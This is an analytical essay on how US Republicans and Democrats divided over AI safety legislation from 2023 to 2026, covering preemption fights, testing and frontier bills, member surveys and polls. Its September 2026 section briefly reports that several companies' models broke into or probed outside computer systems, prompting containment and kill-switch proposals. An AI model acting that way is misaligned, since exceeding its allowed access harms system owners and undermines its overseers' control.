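Congress had passed no general AI law, so state legislatures were writing their own. In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a clause to Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Overriding state laws with federal law is called preemption. Congress usually replaces the state laws with a national rule, but this clause contained none. The House passed the bill, including the clause, by a single vote on 22 May.

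Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican and then a close ally of Trump, had voted for the bill. In June she said she had not known about the clause and would otherwise have voted no. She objected that it violated states' rights and that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to remove the clause. In the Senate, Hawley offered to write an amendment to do so.

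Ted Cruz, by then chairman of the Commerce Committee, tried to save the ban. The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but each clause has to concern federal money, so he made the ban a condition of broadband funding. He also needed Marsha Blackburn's support. Her state, Tennessee, had a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices, and she wanted states to be able to protect children online. On 29 June the two agreed on a five-year ban with exceptions for such laws. She abandoned the deal the next day and, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell, moved to strike the ban from the bill.

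The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in the early hours of 1 July. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

That margin exaggerates Republican opposition. Cruz voted for removal once his compromise had collapsed, and other supporters had no reason to keep defending a proposal that was sure to lose. A year later, Anusha Mathur wrote for the Washington news site NOTUS that the proposal had attracted so much criticism that Senate Republicans almost had to reject it. The Republicans who did the most to defeat it were mainly defending states' rights, children and musicians. Greene came closest to an argument about unknown future dangers. The episode therefore shows that Republican leaders could not simply forbid AI regulation, but it is weak evidence that their members wanted rules for frontier models.

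House Republican leaders tried again that autumn, hoping to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, and gave up in December. Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so supporters of preemption still needed Congress to act.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a new bill, S. 2938, in September 2025. It dropped the independent licensing body of their 2023 framework and would instead have the Energy Department set up a program to test advanced AI systems. Developers would have to take part and hand over information on request. Any that refused could not deploy their systems and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

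The testers would assess the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Romney's group had left out loss of control. Hawley, who had said little about catastrophic risk at the Altman hearing, was now co-sponsoring one of the most demanding safety bills in Congress. But the bill came from one Republican and one Democrat who had worked together since 2023, and a year later they were still asking for a vote.

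### How members of Congress divide

Mathur's survey for NOTUS, published in June 2026, is the best available count of where members of Congress stand on AI. She collected public statements and bills from as many members as she could and classified each member as generally positive toward AI, generally critical or mixed. She then emailed every member to ask whether the label was right. Ten gave interviews, 38 more sent statements, and she changed some labels as a result.

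| | Generally positive toward AI | Generally critical |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Nearly 70% | Less than 15% |
| Democrats | Less than 15% | Nearly 60% |

Mathur gives the total as 256 members, but her party counts (134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents) add up to 255. She sorted slightly less than half of Congress, and members who speak publicly about AI may well have stronger views than those who don't.

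She acknowledges that the sorting was subjective, and the members' replies affected it unevenly. Her first version had a dozen more Democrats in the critical group. When their staff saw the label, many called or wrote to say it was too simple, and she moved those members to "mixed". Only one Republican office asked for a change, saying its member was very positive rather than mixed. Without the Democratic corrections, nearly 70 percent of Democrats would have counted as critical, about the same as the share of Republicans who counted as positive.

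The larger problem is that she measured attitudes to AI in general. She gives an article by Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, calling for faster permits for AI infrastructure as an example of a positive signal, and counts support for a bill to preserve state AI laws as a critical one. A senator could want both more data centers and compulsory tests for biological weapons. Several Democrats who spoke to her were worried about jobs, electricity bills and chatbots that say dangerous things to children.

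The Republicans' replies still bear on safety rules. Tom McClintock of California wrote that the less government was involved, "the better", and Troy Downing of Montana said he wanted a more permissive approach than Democrats did. No Republican told Mathur there should be no regulation at all.

### The government holds back models

The same month, the Trump administration began to exercise more control over frontier models than Biden had. Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, normally meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign countries, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release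 of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

Lawfare described these events in October 2026 in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Calling the system de facto licensing is reasonable, because Trump's officials had taken a model off the market, while Biden's order had given officials no way to stop a release. Republican House leaders had ruled out licensing two years earlier.

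They had done so without the review procedure and right of appeal that Romney's bill included. In early November 2026 The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework. Hawley told Roll Call that he was glad the administration was doing some testing informally but wanted "a little more process around it".

### The Obernolte–Trahan bill

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had chaired the House task force, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would combine federal safety rules with preemption of state laws. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act ran to 269 pages, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In return, it would bar states from making or enforcing laws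 "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported.

The bipartisan draft was a more serious offer than the 2025 ban, because it would preempt state laws for a much shorter time and replace them with federal duties. But a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and some Democrats disliked the preemption.

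Obernolte introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill sets duties that increase with the size of the developer: risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. It had five original co-sponsors, including Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin. Obernolte included the outside audits that Altman had proposed in 2023, but not the license.

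In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for a September committee vote. He also wanted new language on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. House committees approved eleven AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

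### September 2026

Congress came under more pressure that month than at any time since 2023. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives, and several companies disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside computer systems. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that such incidents had "removed lingering doubts" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Ted Lieu, Obernolte's former co-chair, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, promoted a bill that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Trahan appeared at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" that also featured Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser.

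The most powerful Republicans were unmoved. Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax". Mike Johnson, the House speaker, said that companies could police themselves and that a moratorium would end America's lead over China. The House then recessed until after the election.

Senate Republicans were less united. Tillis, who had cast the only vote for the ban on state AI laws, rejected Trump's use of the word "hoax" but wanted industry to write the first rules. John Thune, the majority leader, was negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that built on their 2024 proposal, and Cruz was working on it too. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were considering a legal duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and preemption of state laws. Cantwell, the committee's senior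 Democrat, opposed preemption if the federal standard was weak.

By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that he wanted to move forward but had no bipartisan agreement, so any markup would have to wait until after the election. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. One was from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). A single senator's objection can stop a bill on that route, so these defeats don't show how the party as a whole would have voted.

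Trump chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that committed the companies to internal controls, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. In October he set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who promised to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

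Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model, but only if the model posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The draft would also have preempted some state laws, including California's main frontier AI law. Lau and colleagues report that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and that Anthropic agreed to revise the preemption language and reconsider the thresholds.

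### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined AI with data centers, which are unpopular, so the result is a poor guide to what voters think about catastrophic risk.

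Rijo (2026) judges in *Democrats win Congress* that the result upset Republican plans for preemption. Democrats still cannot pass a safety law alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto whatever passes. Unless Congress passes them first, the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill will expire on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

However, Democrats will control the committees and can issue subpoenas. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running list of the investigations Democrats have promised, including into AI companies, chip sales and data centers.

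Democrats have not settled how to handle AI legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing on AI, and in October he declined to rule out a special House committee on it. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland supported a joint committee, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position on the idea.

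## What caused the split: six explanations tested against the record

There are six main explanations for the split. Each implies something about who should have turned against safety rules first, when, and on what grounds, so the dates help to test them. The main Republican objections came in this order:

| Date | Who objected | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Donald Trump | Censorship |
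| February 2024 | Twenty state attorneys general | Presidential overreach |
| June 2024 | House Republican leaders | New agencies, licenses, spending and lawsuits; China |
| July 2024 | Republican National Committee, in the party platform | Harm to innovation; "Radical Leftwing ideas" |
| July 2024 | J.D. Vance and Ted Cruz | Rules that protect big companies from competitors |

### The agreement was always thin

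Perhaps senators agreed that AI was worrying but never agreed on what to do about it. If so, few people would have changed their minds. Republicans who had never backed strict rules would have opposed them after seeing the details, and the few who had backed them would have continued to do so.

This is largely what happened. Only four of the 49 Republican senators had supported licensing. Romney and Moran turned their framework into a bill, and Hawley still wants compulsory testing. Young agreed with Scalise in June 2024 that there should be no licensing regime, but he had never proposed one.

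Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined what participants agreed on in the six hearings on AI oversight that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped the statements by theme and found three recurring beliefs: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies that build it are advancing American values. Industry witnesses put these beliefs forward and senators repeated them, often with less caution. For example, Altman hoped that AI would one day help with cancer and climate change, but said that current systems could not. Blumenthal later listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses".

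A person can hold all three beliefs and conclude that the government should keep out of the way, as Scalise and Cruz did. Leach's findings therefore help explain why the consensus was fragile. But she quotes only Democratic senators, so her study can't show whether Republicans understood the issue differently. She also says ten of sixteen participants came from industry, which doesn't match her total of 21.

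The weakness of this explanation is that senators agreed on one remedy, testing. Several Republicans sponsored the bill to put the AI Safety Institute into law, and Thune wanted compulsory risk assessments. Disagreement over licensing doesn't explain why Cruz tried to remove an institute that had no power to issue licenses, or why the votes on his amendments mostly followed party lines.

### Biden acted alone

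Adam Thierer, of the conservative-leaning R Street Institute, blames Biden's order. In July 2024 he said it had "quickly politicized this issue and derailed the bipartisan momentum for legislative action", according to Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI-safety order* (2024). He thought the White House should have worked with Congress first.

That March, Thierer (2024) had made the legal case to a House subcommittee in *White House Overreach on AI*, arguing that Biden had used the Defense Production Act to restrain innovation rather than to encourage production. He cited a letter in which twenty state attorneys general made the same complaint.

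If Thierer is right, Republicans should have begun objecting after the executive order of 30 October 2023, complained about presidential power, and welcomed Congress's own bills. The timing fits, since every objection in the table came after the order. The reasons they gave fit less well, since Trump complained about censorship and House Republican leaders rejected the Senate roadmap along with the order. Cruz proposed to bar presidential AI rules that Congress had not authorized, but he also opposed having Congress authorize the institute.

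Thierer had opposed AI licensing in a June 2023 article, almost five months before the order. In February 2024 he wrote that it was unclear whether "this Congress can craft any AI policy" in an election year, and he quoted another analyst's view that a broad national law was unlikely for several years. This is hard to reconcile with his later claim that Biden had derailed growing momentum.

Congress probably would not have legislated even if Biden had not issued his executive order. The order did not stop bipartisan work in the Senate, since Romney's framework, the roadmap and the Commerce Committee's votes all came after it. Republicans controlled both chambers for almost two years after Trump revoked the order, and Congress still passed no law on frontier models. The order mainly gave Trump something to campaign against and associated the testing of AI models with Biden.

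Divyansh Kaushik, a policy analyst, disputed that the order was partisan, telling Defense One that it had support from both parties and mostly gathered information. Republican politicians were attacking the order, but an Ipsos poll in the fall of 2023 found that over 70 percent of both Democrats and Republicans supported many of its measures, such as safety standards and tests.

Safety advocates disagree about whether supporting the order was a mistake. Critics say that advocates should have endorsed only proposals with sponsors from both parties. They point out that the order could not stop a model's release, so it would have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly. They add that only Congress could pass stronger rules, and that bypassing it made Republicans less willing to do so. Defenders reply that Congress was not about to act, that the order drew attention to safety testing, and that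 a company has more reason to fix a problem if it must report it. The critics are right that the order was weak, but waiting for Congress would probably have produced nothing.

### Safety became mixed with bias and speech

The phrase "AI safety" originally referred to the danger that an advanced system would develop aims hostile to humanity. Researchers later warned of biased AI decisions in policing, lending and hiring, as Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* recounted in June 2024. After ChatGPT's release, companies added "guardrails" to stop chatbots from producing lies and hate speech. Some overcorrected, so an image generator might portray the founding fathers as Black. Many on the right took this as proof that AI companies were "woke". Elon Musk campaigned to redefine safety as the removal of such guardrails.

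On this account, the people most concerned about speech should have turned first and complained about bias and censorship. Trump did that in December 2023. The platform's complaint about "Radical Leftwing ideas" and Vance's view that left-wing bias was one of AI's biggest risks also fit. In the Ipsos poll, Republican support was lower for the order's measures on AI in criminal justice and health care than for its safety tests.

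But the list House Republican leaders drew up in June 2024 did not mention bias or speech. Thierer did object to the order's language on "algorithmic discrimination", but on the grounds that it could lead to regulation Congress had not authorized.

Two attempts to separate safety from bias and related issues are a better test. Romney's group left bias, civil rights and speech out of its framework. The group started with two Republican senators, and its bill had the same two eight months later. In July 2024 the Commerce Committee accepted Cruz's amendment against federal guidance on equity, but he still wanted to eliminate the Safety Institute. Mixing the subjects gave Trump his first objection to Biden's order and probably made the order easier to attack, but removing bias from the proposals did not win over the Republican Party.

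### Investors and companies moved the party

Vance is the best evidence for this explanation. Fortune (2024) reported that his ties to Silicon Valley opponents of AI regulation had influenced his views. If investors moved the whole party, Republicans should have turned against regulation after investors began to support them, and for the reasons investors gave, such as protecting start-ups and open source.

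Vance and Cruz did use those reasons. But Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump in July 2024, seven months after Trump had pledged to cancel the order and about a month after House leaders set out their objections, so the endorsement can't have caused either. Investors may have influenced Republicans much earlier, through private lobbying or Andreessen's October 2023 manifesto against regulation, but the dates suggest that they joined a party already moving toward their position.

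The other side also had funding. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) reports in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that Heinrich, Rounds, Young and Blumenthal each had a fellow, and that Blumenthal's had come directly from OpenAI. A 1970 law allowed the arrangement. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress toward long-term risks and away from rules that would affect companies immediately.

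*The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models. Five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, but the two sums aren't equivalent. The first covers several years of grants for many purposes besides lobbying, and the second covers the companies' lobbying on every subject.

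The fellows worked for senators of both parties, and Rounds and Young went on to sponsor the Safety Institute bill, so this funding may have helped keep the Senate's work bipartisan. It also allowed opponents to allege hidden influence. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* connects the fellows' program to Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND research institute, who had once sat on the program's advisory board. In October 2023, Matheny told colleagues that RAND's analyses had "informed" a major executive action due the following week.

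The companies wanted different things. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft backed the Safety Institute bill, which Cruz treated as a reason for suspicion. In 2025, Republican distrust of large technology companies worked against the industry when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposed ban on state AI laws. Thierer, who first proposed the ban, called "the animus surrounding Big Tech" the "differentiating factor", according to R Street Institute's *How a GOP rift doomed a ban on state AI laws*.

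### Rivalry with China came first

In 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee, by then under Cruz, declared that the United States "must beat China in the AI race" and presented European-style regulation as the alternative to innovation. A common version of this explanation attributes the split to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap, capable model alarmed American investors in January 2025. If DeepSeek caused the split, Republicans should have turned against AI regulation after that month.

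Republicans turned against AI regulation well before DeepSeek. In March 2024, Thierer warned the House subcommittee that the country should not "shoot itself in the foot" in a technological race with China. He added that if a Chinese company had launched a system like ChatGPT first, it would have been a "Sputnik moment" for America. Scalise and Cruz both used the China argument that summer. DeepSeek may have strengthened the argument, but opponents of regulation had already been using it for at least ten months.

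Concern about China began even earlier and was not limited to Republicans. Leach records that at the Altman hearing in May 2023, the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce Communist Party values.

Rivalry with China can also lead to support for safety rules. Hawley and Blumenthal included export controls in their licensing framework, and Romney's group wanted safeguards because adversaries might misuse American models. Both parties shared the concern about China, and supporters of licensing used it too, so it can't by itself explain why Republicans turned against safety rules. It gave them a respectable argument for a position that many of them already preferred.

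Voters are less persuaded than party leaders by the argument that regulation could cause the United States to fall behind China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 survey in which most voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Republicans opposed regulation more than Democrats or independents did.

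### Members and voters followed their president

Many people have no firm opinion on a new technology and take their cue from their party's leaders. If that happened here, leaders should have moved first and members and voters afterward. Opinions should also have shifted when the presidency changed hands.

The sociologist Jason Jones has collected the most detailed evidence on timing. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) reports his survey of 8,551 American adults between April 2024 and May 2026. His program recruits 11 adults a day from Prolific, an online panel, and pays each of them 30 cents to rate their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a seven-point scale.

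Republicans' average support for AI rose above Democrats' in December 2024, the month after Trump's election, and stayed above it. Jones suggests that people may support a powerful technology more when their own party holds power. Overall support fell from an average of 0.99 in the first 30 days of the survey to 0.46 in the last 30, on a scale from −3 to +3.

The sample is not fully representative, and 11 people a day is about 330 a month, so each party's monthly average rests on a small group. More importantly, the question is about developing AI, not making it safe, and someone can want both more AI and strict tests for the most dangerous models. The timing also fits poorly with a simple party cue, because the parties' lines did not cross until after Trump won, though he had been attacking Biden's order for a year.

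Pew Research Center found a similar reversal in whether people trust the government to regulate AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares the results with those from 2024:

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
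|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to develop AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Trust changed more among Democrats than among Republicans. Pew Research Center (2025) reported that Republicans were already the more trusting party in March 2025, so much of the reversal seems to have happened quickly. But a Democrat who doubts that Trump will regulate AI well may want regulation more than before.

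Four other polls come closer to measuring whether people want rules or a slower pace. Gallup asked in 2025 whether the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked early in 2026 whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults that September. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people in October.

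| Poll | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety and security rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |
| Labow, September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |
| Millman, October 2026 | Government is doing too little to regulate AI | 86% | 68% |

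Republican voters are less worried than Democrats, but most of them want more regulation than their leaders do. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Republicans and Democrats said it was very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23 percent of adults chose the Democrats, 21 percent the Republicans and 39 percent neither. Voters may have followed their leaders on whether to trust the government, but they did not adopt Trump's view that the danger is a "hoax".

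Most of these questions don't mention catastrophic risk. People who want regulation may be thinking of jobs, privacy or electricity bills, and the California survey also asked about data centers. The polls therefore can't show that Republican voters would support licensing or any particular bill.

The explanation fits members of Congress better. House Republican leaders set out their objections six months after Trump's pledge, and Cruz cited the platform when he moved to repeal the order. Some safety advocates who spoke to Republican staff in 2025 found them open to reducing catastrophic risk but waiting for the administration's position. Still, it is hard to tell whether Republicans were following Trump or agreed with him, since they had other reasons to dislike new agencies. They also did not always follow him, as the defeat of the ban on state AI laws showed.

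### Two dissenting views

Some advocates think AI would have divided the parties no matter what advocates did. They argue that in a two-party system, any subject that matters enough to voters becomes partisan, and that AI will affect almost everything. They also expect opposition to AI companies to gather on the left, where people are more willing to regulate big business. Some of them would ally with labor unions, while others would keep AI out of the headlines and pass modest bills quietly. Other advocates blame their own movement for working too closely with Democrats and alienating Trump's supporters.

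The record so far gives little support to the claim that public attention caused the split. Fortune reported in July 2024 that AI was not yet a top concern for voters, but Republican leaders had already turned against safety rules by then. In 2026, when AI received far more attention, Hawley, Thune, Obernolte and Nathaniel Moran were all working with Democrats on safety bills. The parties could still divide further as the next presidential election approaches, so the record doesn't settle whether they can avoid a lasting split.

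The opposite view is that AI safety never lost its bipartisan support. Supporters of this view can cite the polls and the FRONTIER Act, which has sponsors from both parties. Brookings describes AI policy as polarized, but finds that both Trump administrations and Biden's recognized the need for rules on the government's own use of AI. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (March 2026) reported that a White House plan for AI legislation had revealed divisions among Republicans, including over AI's effects on children.

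This view is right about voters and some members, but it leaves out who decides what Congress votes on. Republican leaders had more power than the party's dissenters, and by mid-September 2026 they had not brought to the floor any of the AI bills that House committees approved that summer.
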